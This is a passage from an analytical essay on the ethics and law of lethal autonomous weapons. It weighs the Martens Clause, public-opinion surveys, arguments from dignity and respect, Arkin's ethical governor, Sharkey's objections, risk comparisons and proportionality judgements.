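- It tells lawyers to interpret unclear rules in the light of humanity and public conscience.
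- It makes humanity and public conscience sources of law, so that a weapon can be illegal because it offends them.

Britain read the Martens Clause narrowly when the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in the 1990s. It argued that the clause does not by itself make a weapon illegal, and that opponents would have to find a prohibition in customary law. In its 1996 opinion, the court called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but did not settle which reading was right. It also could not say whether using nuclear weapons would be illegal if a state's survival was at stake. Since appeals to public conscience did not settle the legality of nuclear weapons, they are unlikely to settle that of sentry guns.

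The Martens Clause seems best read as a guide to interpretation, which avoids the problems with two other readings. If the clause only repeated that customary law applies, its words about humanity and conscience would add nothing. Treating conscience as a source of law would bind states to rules they never accepted, and nobody has said who determines what conscience dictates. As a guide to interpretation, the clause would not allow public opposition to autonomous weapons to create a ban, but that opposition could support the view that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must be people who judge each attack.

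Governments can also object that the clause does not apply to autonomous weapons because the rules on distinction and proportionality already cover them. This objection is too broad, because those rules cover every weapon and the clause would therefore never apply to any.

### What the surveys find

The best-known figures come from polls that Ipsos ran for campaigners who want a ban. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports a December 2018 survey in which 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. In Turkey 78% were opposed, while in India 50% were in favour. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports a survey two years later of 20,505 adults in 28 countries, in which an average of 61% were again opposed.

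Stop Killer Robots' *61% opposed to the development of Killer Robots* (2019) gives the reasons behind the first of these results. Opponents could evidently give more than one reason: 66% said that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", and 54% that they would be unaccountable. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 42% worried about technical failures in the later survey. Roughly 40% of everyone in the 2018 survey (66% of 61%) objected to machines killing as such. Some of the other opponents may only want a more reliable weapon.

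More recent American polls used different questions. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll from a technology think tank. Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* reports one from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

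| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 26 countries, 2018 | Use of lethal autonomous weapons | 61% against, 22% in favour |
| Gallup, US, 2025 | American development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 48% against, 39% in favour |
| Gallup, US, 2025 | The same, if other countries develop them first | 53% in favour |
| ITIF, US, February 2026 | Should a human always make the final decision before lethal force? | 79% yes |
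| Rocco, US, 2026 | Should decisions on lethal force in war involve meaningful human judgment? | 75% yes |

These answers are compatible, since someone could want the United States to own such weapons as a deterrent and still want a person to make the final decision. But campaigners could cite the last two rows, and arms manufacturers could cite the third. In the ITIF survey, 75% also said that AI was *not yet* reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, a reason for oversight that better software could remove.

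Some survey questions combine two issues, which makes the answers hard to interpret. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026), 66% of respondents thought the military should definitely or probably have safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. A respondent who worried only about surveillance would also have said yes.

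For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses in the survey, conducted in January 2026, ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. This autonomous weapon was rated least appropriate in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

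This opposition looks much milder than what Ipsos found. The difference may come from the question, which described a defensive system that attacks "enemy units" on a battlefield, or from the countries surveyed, so it doesn't show that opposition has declined. Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people rejected lethal autonomy on principle. Those who did were less likely to approve of the defence system, but belief that AI benefits society in general predicted answers about four times as strongly. Apparent moral judgements about these weapons may therefore partly reflect people's opinions about AI.

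### Does opposition under pressure still count as conscience?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz had already tested how firm the opposition is, using two survey experiments on Americans in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016). Support for developing autonomous weapons rose when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and people became more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops. In a later talk, reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that "all of a sudden those moral qualms go away" once adversaries have the technology.

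Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found widespread opposition to autonomous weapons among Americans, replied to Horowitz in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She objected that he had led people to think about military advantage without mentioning unwanted side effects or moral concerns. In her view, he had measured when people depart from their moral baseline rather than measuring their conscience.

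Carpenter has a point. Many people who condemn torture would probably accept it if a pollster described a hidden bomb, but we don't conclude that torture is consistent with public conscience, because a conviction can be sincere and still give way under pressure. But people fill in missing context themselves, perhaps from films, so a question without context isn't neutral either. And governments will decide about these weapons under the sort of pressure Horowitz described.

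Later experiments suggest that people oppose autonomous weapons for different reasons. Horowitz and Maxey's *Morally opposed?* (2026) found that moral conviction is common, but that some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially on whether the weapons protect civilians. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes depend considerably on whether people think the weapons make more mistakes than human-operated systems. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, found that Americans, Brazilians, Germans and Chinese reacted similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

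### Sparrow's argument from respect

An intuition deserves more weight if there is a reason behind it. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) looks for a reason behind the intuition against autonomous weapons. He grants that in some settings, such as submarine warfare, these weapons might one day tell targets apart more reliably than people do, so the reason cannot be simply that the weapons make mistakes.

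He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat the people we attack as persons. Whatever we intentionally do to someone should be aimed at them as a subject and express an attitude they could recognise. A guard who checks whether the man in his sights is a combatant acknowledges that this man might have a right not to die. If the sentry gun makes the choice, this relationship seems to be missing, since nobody decides whether the man should live.

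Sparrow acknowledges the weakness of this argument. It depends on the gun being the killer, but a gun that isn't a moral agent is more plausibly a tool of the officer who switched it on. The officer can then stand in the required relationship to the victims without knowing who they will be. Someone who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know whom it will kill either, and a landmine's victims aren't even determined when it is laid. The comparison may not help the case for robots much, though, because many people are uneasy about landmines too.

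He therefore falls back on a weaker argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. We must not treat even our enemies in a way that expresses disrespect for their humanity.
2. Social conventions partly determine which kinds of treatment express disrespect.
3. Most people feel strongly that sending a robot to kill someone expresses disrespect for the value of a human life.
4. An officer who sends one therefore disrespects the people it kills, and this justifies a treaty that bans such weapons as evil in themselves.

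The treatment of corpses illustrates the second premise. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, yet nearly everyone regards it as a crime. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention and may change, but people who knowingly break the convention still show contempt for the dead. For Sparrow, sending a robot is likewise part of how the officer treats the enemy, and it can be disrespectful even if a helicopter crew would have fired the same missile and caused the same wound. This answers the common reply that it makes no difference to the victim which of them fires.

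The surveys give the third premise less support than it needs. Only about 40% of the people in the 2018 survey said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and the reasons they could choose didn't mention disrespect. Half of the Indian respondents were in favour of the weapons. The convention against mutilating corpses is far more widely accepted. If armies buy thousands of sentry guns and people get used to them, the convention against the guns may disappear, and the disrespect along with it. Sparrow admits that his case is weaker than critics of these weapons might prefer. His case still gives opponents a reason to seek a ban soon, while the feeling is strong, though someone who wants the guns could decide to wait for that feeling to fade.

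### The argument from dignity

Sparrow is mainly concerned with what the attacker expresses. Arguments from dignity, which also appear in the ICRC's 2018 report, start with what the victim is owed.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that a human being somewhere has to make the decision to use lethal force and bear the moral weight of each life lost, which a machine cannot do. He thought that killing by machine reduces people to objects that match a description and leaves victims with nobody whose humanity they could appeal to. He asked governments to suspend work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules.

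Peter Asaro argues that killings by autonomous weapons are arbitrary, partly by comparing them with trials. A defendant has a right to a judge who weighs the case, and most of us would object to software that convicted people, even if it made fewer errors than judges do. But killing in war is not much like a trial, because a soldier may lawfully shoot someone for wearing the enemy's uniform, without considering anything that person has done.

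The usual reply to both is that death in war is seldom dignified. A gunner who shells a trench from ten kilometres away doesn't consider the individual men in it, and they cannot appeal to him. Some soldiers shoot with complete indifference. If these deaths are acceptable, it is hard to see what the victim of a sentry gun has lost.

The example of the indifferent soldier is the weaker part of this reply. A judge who signs a sentence without reading the file wrongs the defendant, but this doesn't show that courts can do without judges. Likewise, a soldier who doesn't care whom he shoots falls short of a standard that other soldiers meet. The example of shelling is harder to answer, because the gunner may do everything right and most people accept shelling as a normal part of war. Anyone who objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity must therefore either condemn much modern use of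 artillery or explain how it differs from the use of autonomous weapons.

One possible difference is what the machine replaces. A sentry gun replaces a guard who would have looked at the people approaching the post and might have noticed that one was a frightened boy. The shell did not replace anyone who could see into the trench. On this view, dignity counts against using autonomous weapons where a person would otherwise have faced the victim. It hardly counts against the munition at sea, because the alternative there is a missile fired from over the horizon. Neither Heyns nor Asaro limits the argument in this way, but it is easier to defend with the limit.

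It also matters what the possible victims want. Suppose the shepherds near the border post know that human guards shoot more of them by mistake than the gun would, and they prefer the gun. It would be odd to protect their dignity by overruling them. Sparrow discusses a similar claim, that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by their own army. He replies that such consent is in effect coerced, because people are choosing between two threats they did nothing to deserve. He is right that their preference doesn't make the attacks just. But if one of the two threats is coming anyway, their preference is a good reason to choose the one they fear less.

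### How far to trust disgust

Perhaps many people simply recoil and have no further reason for their objection. In 1997 the bioethicist Leon Kass defended what he called the wisdom of repugnance, arguing that our revulsion at human cloning may express an understanding we can't fully put into words. The standard reply is that people have also recoiled from things that harmed nobody. In 1958 about 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people, and few of us now believe that the majority's disapproval reflected moral understanding.

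Opposition to autonomous weapons differs somewhat from that case. Surveys record a judgement, which may or may not involve disgust. Evidence about errors can persuade many opponents, which would be unlikely if they felt only revulsion. Ignorance doesn't obviously explain the opposition either, since Carpenter found more of it among better educated Americans and those who followed the news most closely. Autonomous weapons are also used to kill, and killing, unlike marriage, needs a justification in any case.

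However, opposition that depends on error rates adds little to an argument from outcomes. Only the opposition that would remain after perfect test results rests on intuition alone, and the surveys don't show how large a share that is.

Ethics can't do without intuitions. As Sparrow says, ethical theories try to explain and systematise the intuitions of well-informed people, and even the belief that fewer deaths are better depends on an intuition. If many people feel that using a weapon is wrong, and still feel this after learning how it works, their intuition is therefore some evidence that using it is wrong, though they can overrule it if it conflicts with intuitions they are more sure of. Such intuitions also deserve political weight because armies kill in their citizens' name, and citizens may reasonably refuse to have this done in a way most of them find abhorrent, at least if they give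 up little by refusing.

For the sentry gun, this seems enough to put the burden of proof on the army. The army should have to show that the gun protects people much better than guards would, not just that it saves a few salaries. If it can, the shepherds have the stronger claim, because they would bear the extra risk of a ban and most of the people in the surveys would not.

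## Ethics as outcomes

Supporters of autonomous weapons think machines such as sentry guns will often protect civilians better than human guards would, because soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion as well as by honest mistake.

### Arkin's case against the human soldier

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known version of this argument, in research that the US Army helped to fund. He doesn't expect machines to behave perfectly in war, only better than people. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives six reasons for this:

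- A machine doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure of its target.
- It may have better sensors than a soldier, such as radar that penetrates walls.
- It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement.
- It need not share the human habit, under stress, of fitting new information to existing beliefs. Arkin thinks this habit contributed to the shooting down of the Iranian airliner in 1988.
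- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- If it works alongside soldiers, it can record and report their crimes.

The first reason is probably the most convincing. A guard who sees a man approaching with something long in his hands may feel he has to shoot first. An autonomous gun can wait, because if the man fires, the army loses only a machine. But a guard watching the man on a screen from a bunker can also wait and use the better sensors. The first reason and the one about sensors therefore support taking soldiers out of danger, which remote control already does. Only the reasons about emotion, bias and speed clearly favour letting the machine decide.

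Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from the US Army Surgeon General's 2006 survey of soldiers and marines deployed to Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians. When asked whether they would report a comrade who had killed or injured an innocent person, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would.

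This is good evidence that anger matters and that official records miss many offences. It doesn't show how often soldiers kill civilians unlawfully, which is the rate a machine would have to improve on.

Emotions can also save lives. Arkin himself cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at the enemy. Historians have questioned that figure, but a machine would lack any reluctance to kill that soldiers feel. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) describes the worry that a robot would follow its orders and shoot an enemy who looks about to give up, when a soldier might have spared him.

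Arkin is more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. He thinks there may be a moral imperative to use the machines if they one day obey the law better than soldiers, and compares this to Human Rights Watch's view that armies fighting in cities should use precision-guided bombs. He would also confine the machines to narrow tasks, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. The sentry gun would fit the last of these.

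### The ethical governor

Arkin and his colleagues designed a piece of software to make such a machine obey the law. They named it the "ethical governor" after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself, and it can block the attack. It works roughly like this:

1. The sensors assign each possible target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the machine may not fire, though it can try to get a better view.
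2. The governor turns the available information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. It checks whether any rule of engagement *requires* the attack. If none does, the machine holds fire.
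5. It searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to others, and blocks the attack if even the best option does too much harm for a target of that importance.

The team tried this on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. That rule would not have protected the soldiers if they had held the funeral in an open field.

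In the other test, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected every release point that would damage either building and found one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi. It permitted this release because the team had given it a table showing how much civilian harm is allowed for targets of each importance level, from 1 to 5. The table's values, which were hypothetical, allow no civilian harm at level 1 and even high civilian harm at level 5.

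So the people who filled in the table, rather than the governor, judged how many taxi passengers a convoy is worth. Lawyers can debate the table before a war, without the pressure of combat, which is an advantage. But five levels seem unlikely to cover everything a commander ought to consider.

The simulation also supplied the governor with correctly identified targets, so it tested the reasoning but not target identification. Arkin acknowledges this and lists telling combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems" that remain.

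### Sparing one's own soldiers

Arkin is mainly concerned with civilians, while the philosopher Bradley Strawser starts from the people who do the fighting. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) quotes Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk. Under this principle, commanders who order someone to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that doesn't violate justice, make the world worse, or expose that person to potentially lethal risk. They may impose such a risk only if it helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot.

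Strawser concludes that armies fighting for a just cause have a duty to use remotely piloted drones instead of crewed aircraft when drones can do the job just as well. One objection is that soldiers ought to take risks to protect civilians. Olsthoorn replies that a drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft and give its operators a better view. If that also makes civilians safer, sending a pilot shows courage but does not protect them any better.

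The principle doesn't lead Strawser to accept autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser defend two objections to them. One is that moral decisions need judgement, which no list of rules can capture.

In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA, Erich Riesen argues that Strawser's principle should also cover psychological and moral risk, meaning the risk of trauma and of being to blame for a wrongful death. Drone crews are far from danger but still suffer from post-traumatic stress, which autonomous weapons could spare them. On this argument, autonomous weapons only have to comply with the law as well as human-controlled weapons do.

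Riesen adds that blame for mistakes would spread from a young operator to the designers, testers and regulators. He considers this an improvement, just as it is better for a hundred people to feel slight pain than for one person to feel all of it. He thinks spreading blame thinly might make a drone pilot careless but cannot affect how a machine behaves. However, an officer deciding where to send the machine may also take less care if he expects to bear only a hundredth of the blame.

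### What sensors and software cannot distinguish

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who wants a ban, attacks Arkin's case at its weakest point. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, objects that the governor has no access to the world. It depends entirely on other people's future inventions to distinguish a wounded soldier from a baby. He thinks robots lack three things:

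- sensors that can separate civilians from fighters or recognise someone who is surrendering;
- a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code, since Additional Protocol I says only that a civilian is someone who isn't a combatant;
- the common sense to understand what is going on in a battle.

The first point has weakened because software recognises objects in pictures far better than it did in 2012. The second is harder to overcome. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) explains that a weapon would detect "proxy indicators", such as contours or gestures, whereas legal protection depends on whether a person belongs to an armed force or is taking part in the fighting. A shepherd carrying a rifle may look the same to any sensor as a fighter carrying one.

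They may also look identical to a guard, but the guard can call out, or remember that this man comes past every Tuesday with his goats. Sharkey's objection shows that recognising a rifle is only a small part of the task. It doesn't prove that a machine must always do worse, because an engineer might give the gun a loudspeaker and a memory.

Sharkey also distinguishes the easy problem of proportionality, choosing the weapon and aim that do the least harm, from the hard problem of whether to attack at all. The US military already has software for the easy problem. If a school with two hundred children is near the target, the software may find a bomb that kills only fifty of them. Arkin's governor solves the easy problem by calculation and looks up its answer to the hard one in the table.

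Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) claims that fully autonomous robots "would be incapable" of meeting the law's standards. Arkin answers that saying so doesn't make it true, and that he sees no fundamental scientific barrier to meeting them. Sharkey, more cautiously, suspects that human-level discrimination may be beyond computers, but admits that a breakthrough could prove him wrong.

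Arkin and Sharkey therefore agree on much of what machines could do when they wrote. They disagree about how to act while nobody knows what machines will be able to do. Arkin wants a moratorium on the weapons while research continues, and Sharkey wants a ban. Either policy would keep unreliable weapons off the battlefield, so the choice depends largely on whether governments would wait for proof that the weapons were reliable, and on what else would change once they had them.

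### Fewer mistakes per strike, more deaths

A safer weapon can kill more people if an army uses it more often. In a hypothetical example, an air force carries out 200 drone strikes a year, with a human pilot choosing each target, and one strike in ten kills a civilian by mistake. It then buys autonomous drones that make this mistake half as often. Because they are cheap and need no pilots, the air force now carries out 600 strikes a year, and civilian deaths rise from 20 to 30.

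| Invented figures | Piloted drones | Autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes per year | 200 | 600 |
| Wrongful deaths per strike | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Wrongful deaths per year | 20 | 30 |

The total number of wrongful deaths is the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of wrongful deaths per strike. If a new weapon halves the wrongful deaths per strike, the total still rises if the number of strikes more than doubles.

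Whether the new drones make matters worse depends on what the 400 extra strikes replace. If the air force would otherwise have done nothing, deaths rise from 20 to 30. If 200 of the strikes replace artillery attacks that would each have killed an average of 0.2 civilians by mistake, deaths fall from 60 (20 from drones and 40 from artillery) to 30, even though the drones' error rates are the same as in the first case.

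Something like the first case has happened with remotely piloted drones. Olsthoorn accepts that they may kill fewer civilians than crewed aircraft would on the same mission, but notes that governments also use them where they would never send a crewed aircraft, such as in targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen. Those strikes killed civilians who would have lived if there had been no strike.

Amoroso and Tamburrini make the same point about whole wars. If fewer soldiers are killed or traumatised, voters have less reason to object, and governments may go to war more readily. Riesen replies that this applies to every technology that makes fighting safer, and that how much it lowers the threshold for war is an empirical question. He is right about both, but the objection could still be correct, for drones as well as autonomous weapons. It is also unclear why the burden of proof should fall only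 on those who fear more wars.

### When other countries have them too

Any benefit also depends on who else gets the weapons. Sharkey (2019) warns of falling prices and an arms race that would be hard to stop, and adds that an enemy might trick a robot into killing the wrong people. If a careful country built a sentry gun that rarely shot civilians, other governments might copy it without the safeguards that make it hold fire. The worldwide effect could then be bad even though the first country's test results were genuine.

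Opponents of a ban reply that refusing to build the weapons won't stop anyone else. Arkin doubts that governments could enforce a ban, and recalls that the Pope banned the crossbow in 1139. But Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, cite the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines as evidence that countries can agree to give up a weapon. They also think agreement is easier before armies depend on the weapon. A fair comparison would therefore set a world with the weapons against a world with a ban that some countries ignore.

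Escalation is a different problem because it can happen even if every weapon works as designed. In 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, partly because trading programs reacted to one another. Horowitz raises the possibility that military systems could interact in a similar way. Two navies might each program their ships to fire when an approaching vessel behaves in a threatening way. One ship turns to avoid a collision, the other's software classes the turn as an attack, and both fire before an officer understands what is happening. Testing either ship alone would not reveal this risk.

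Horowitz thinks the risk depends on the kind of weapon. He sees little difference between munitions like the Harpy and existing missiles, because a person still decides to launch them. He worries more about machines that patrol by themselves, and most about software that plans whole operations.

### Hit rates from Ukraine

Much of the recent field evidence concerns autonomous terminal guidance, a narrower use of autonomy than Arkin had in mind. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot near the end of the flight. With terminal guidance, the pilot locks the drone onto an object in the video, and software steers the drone the rest of the way. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20%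 to about 70–80%.

That would be a large improvement for the soldiers who use these drones. If the attempts are independent, a hit takes an average of five to ten drones at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher ones. But such wartime figures are hard to check, because the people who launch or sell the drones usually decide which attempts to count.

Even if the figures are exactly right, they don't bear much on the dispute between Arkin and Sharkey. A hit means that the drone struck the object the pilot had chosen, whether or not that object was a lawful target. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pilots lock onto ninety military vehicles and ten civilian vans they have mistaken for military ones, and send one drone at each.

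| Invented figures | 20% hit rate | 80% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles hit | 18 | 72 |
| Civilian vans hit | 2 | 8 |

With the better guidance, drones hit four times as many of the targets pilots choose, including those chosen by mistake. The guidance may still save civilians, since fewer drones go astray and crash into houses, but it doesn't correct the pilot's mistake. A drone whose pilot chose the particular vehicle also isn't an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

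Sharkey complains that the Harpy cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. An enemy air-defence radar on a school roof is normally still a lawful target, so the Harpy may have identified it correctly, but the attack could still break the rules on proportionality or precautions. Even a perfect hit rate against radars would not rule out such violations.

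The ICRC knows of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons that target people, so supporters and opponents are still arguing without a record of how these weapons perform in war.

### What a real comparison would need

Dakota Digital Academy's *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* defends Arkin's standard, that a machine needs only to do better than the average human soldier. That is a low bar if the army could instead give a well-trained soldier the same sensors and a safe place to sit. A useful comparison would include this soldier, and it would need at least these numbers:

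- how many attacks each side of the comparison made, in what surroundings, and how many it called off;
- how many people each killed or wounded, and how many were civilians, according to someone other than the army;
- how often each missed a lawful target, since a gun that never fires has a perfect record with civilians;
- how many attacks the army would have made without the new weapon, and by what means.

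Surroundings matter because a low number of civilian deaths in the open sea doesn't show how the same weapon would do in a town.

Simpson and Müller explain why single cases prove little. If one patient hallucinates after taking a malaria drug, we can't tell whether the drug is acceptably safe until we know how many others took it without trouble. The same applies to the sentry gun, which in the earlier example shot two civilians in ten thousand encounters while the guards shot five. By the usual statistical standards, an army would have to observe about 60,000 encounters with each to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference that small. It could collect many of them in trials with actors and dummy weapons, but then it would have to show that real shepherds behave like the actors. If it updated the software halfway through, it might have to start again.

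Deaths from real attacks are even harder to count. *Ethical and IHL issues in military robotics* (Sharkey, 2013) reproduces Bureau of Investigative Journalism figures on 359 American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and early 2013. The strikes killed between 473 and 889 civilians, or 1.3 to 2.5 per strike. With a range this wide, a new weapon could cut civilian deaths by almost half and the improvement might not be detectable.

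### How much data could settle

Good trials could settle much of the dispute about the sentry gun, because it stays in one place, faces a limited range of situations and replaces guards whose mistakes the army could also measure. If the army published the results and let outsiders repeat the tests, people who care only about shootings at the post would have little left to argue about.

Data help much less in judging whether wars will become more likely because they are cheaper to fight, or whether two navies' software will start a battle. These events are rare, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the weapons. Yet one additional war could do more harm than better targeting had prevented. Historical evidence on drones can make these fears more or less reasonable, but it can't give a figure comparable to a gun's error rate.

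People also have to decide which results count, which no trial can settle. Arkin counts mainly civilian lives and property, while Strawser and Riesen add the lives and mental health of the army's own soldiers. Hardly anyone says how much the lives of enemy soldiers should count, although a weapon that can safely wait might allow more of them to be taken prisoner. If the gun saves four guards but shoots one more shepherd, two people who accept these figures can still disagree about whether the outcome is better.

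For Simpson and Müller, the main question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, so the option with the lowest total is not always the right one. Suppose the guards' five mistakes fall on shepherds more or less at random, while both of the gun's mistakes fall on old men whose walking sticks it misidentifies as rifles. The total has gone down, but the old men are in more danger than before. Careful record-keeping would reveal this. Whether the army may ask the old men to bear that risk for the sake of the others is a moral question, and the old men should probably have some say in it.

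## Ethics as compliance with the law

If an army's lawyers have approved a sentry gun and the soldiers at a border post follow the rules, a minister could say that the gun needs no further ethical defence. This view is attractive because nearly all governments accept the basic rules of humanitarian law, and both sides in a war can read them in advance. A lieutenant can also follow them without having to work out a moral theory under fire.

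Some governments now write this standard into contracts. According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes ethical considerations among the "blockers" to be removed, and requires "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services. A company that signs such a contract presumably cannot object when its software helps with a legal attack that its engineers find abhorrent.

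### Control as whatever keeps an attack lawful

If legality is the standard, human control matters only as a way of achieving it. Tim McFarland comes close to this view in a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, which doesn't represent the organisation's position. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People write the software that runs an autonomous weapon, including any method by which it learns.
2. Unless something malfunctions, that software determines when the weapon attacks.
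3. The weapon therefore doesn't take decisions away from people. It carries out a decision process that people specified earlier, whereas a crew with an ordinary weapon decides during the attack.
4. Meaningful human control means using "whatever measures are necessary, whether human or technical", to keep an operation within the commander's intent and all legal, ethical and other constraints.

On this view, a commander may need a person in the loop over a town and nobody in the loop at sea.

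The third step is too quick, because the programmers of Matthias's Mars vehicle wrote the method by which it learned but didn't decide that it should drive into a hole. McFarland relies on more than authorship, though. He would let armed forces use autonomous weapons only as far as they can show that the weapons stay within the constraints, which is much stricter than the position of Crootof's State Z. According to a reply under the post, apparently his, developers would also have to limit in advance what a weapon can learn. The reply doesn't settle whether each significant new behaviour would need its own legal review.

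McFarland also doesn't reduce ethics to law. He thinks that if arguments from dignity or public conscience are persuasive, states could require a minimum of human involvement for those reasons, without confusing that involvement with control. People could then accept that the munition over the exclusion zone is under control and still object to it.

His definition gives engineers something to test, provided that somebody can tell them what the law requires. For proportionality, this is difficult.

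### A proportionality assessment

Suppose a commander wants to bomb an enemy air-defence radar parked beside a block of flats. The proportionality rule forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive.

The commander's staff believe that forty people are asleep in the building. Their software gives a 10% chance that the bomb will bring down the front wall and kill twelve of them. Otherwise, it predicts that flying fragments will kill one. The expected number of deaths is:

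0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.1

Destroying the radar would leave a gap in the enemy's air defences for two days. The staff think there is a 60% chance that aircraft could use the gap to destroy an ammunition depot.

| Question | Type of answer | What could show that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How many people are in the building? | Estimate | A count of the residents |
| How many will the bomb probably kill? | Estimate | The results of many similar strikes |
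| How likely are the aircraft to reach the depot? | Estimate | The record of similar raids |
| How much is destroying the depot worth? | Partly estimate, partly evaluation | Events can show how much the enemy needed it, but not how much that matters |
| Should a small chance of twelve deaths weigh more than its share of the average? | Evaluation | Only argument |
| Are 2.1 expected deaths excessive for this advantage? | Evaluation | Only argument |

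After a strike, investigators can count the dead and assess how well the software worked, but they can't determine from that evidence whether two deaths were too many. The law also judges an attack by what the commander could expect beforehand, so an attack may be lawful even if it kills twelve people by bad luck, or unlawful even if it happens to kill nobody.

Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have done. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed this standard in 2000. It acknowledged that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh civilian injuries against military advantage differently. The standard excludes clearly unreasonable judgements, but it doesn't determine how many civilian deaths the destruction of a radar would justify.

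### Does the law require a human judge?

Few people object to a machine making the estimates. The dispute is about the evaluation, and the law can be read in two ways.

On the stricter reading, a person must evaluate the particular attack. The protocol puts the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a reasonable commander is someone who can give reasons. *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (MacIntosh, 2016) describes a "deliberation" conception of law that supports this reading. On this conception, legal rules are inherently ambiguous, and applying them means arguing about what they require in each case. If "excessive" is ambiguous in this way, software can give the commander an estimate of 2.1 deaths, but comparing that number with a stored limit isn't the judgement the law requires.

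On the more permissive reading, people can do the evaluation beforehand and let the machine apply it. A commander might decide that a weapon may attack a radar only if it detects nobody within 200 metres. A human has then judged how much harm is acceptable, and the protocol sets no deadline for that judgement. This fits what MacIntosh calls the "rote" conception of law, in which people apply clear rules literally and without exception.

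The philosopher MacIntosh argues that the values behind the rule of law require us to automate it as far as possible. Soldiers are partial and get tired, while programmers can work away from the pressure of battle and have other people check their work for bias. He imagines a government that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies will use the weapons for revenge. The government might spare more lives by sending autonomous weapons it has programmed itself instead.

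He also thinks legal reasoning is easier to automate than perception. A program can find mistakes in a tax return more easily than it can recognise a signature on a cheque. His claim is plausible for taxes and for the 200-metre rule. But for the block of flats, the program can only do the arithmetic, and someone still has to decide how many deaths are too many. Arkin's ethical governor had the same limitation, since people had to fill in its table.

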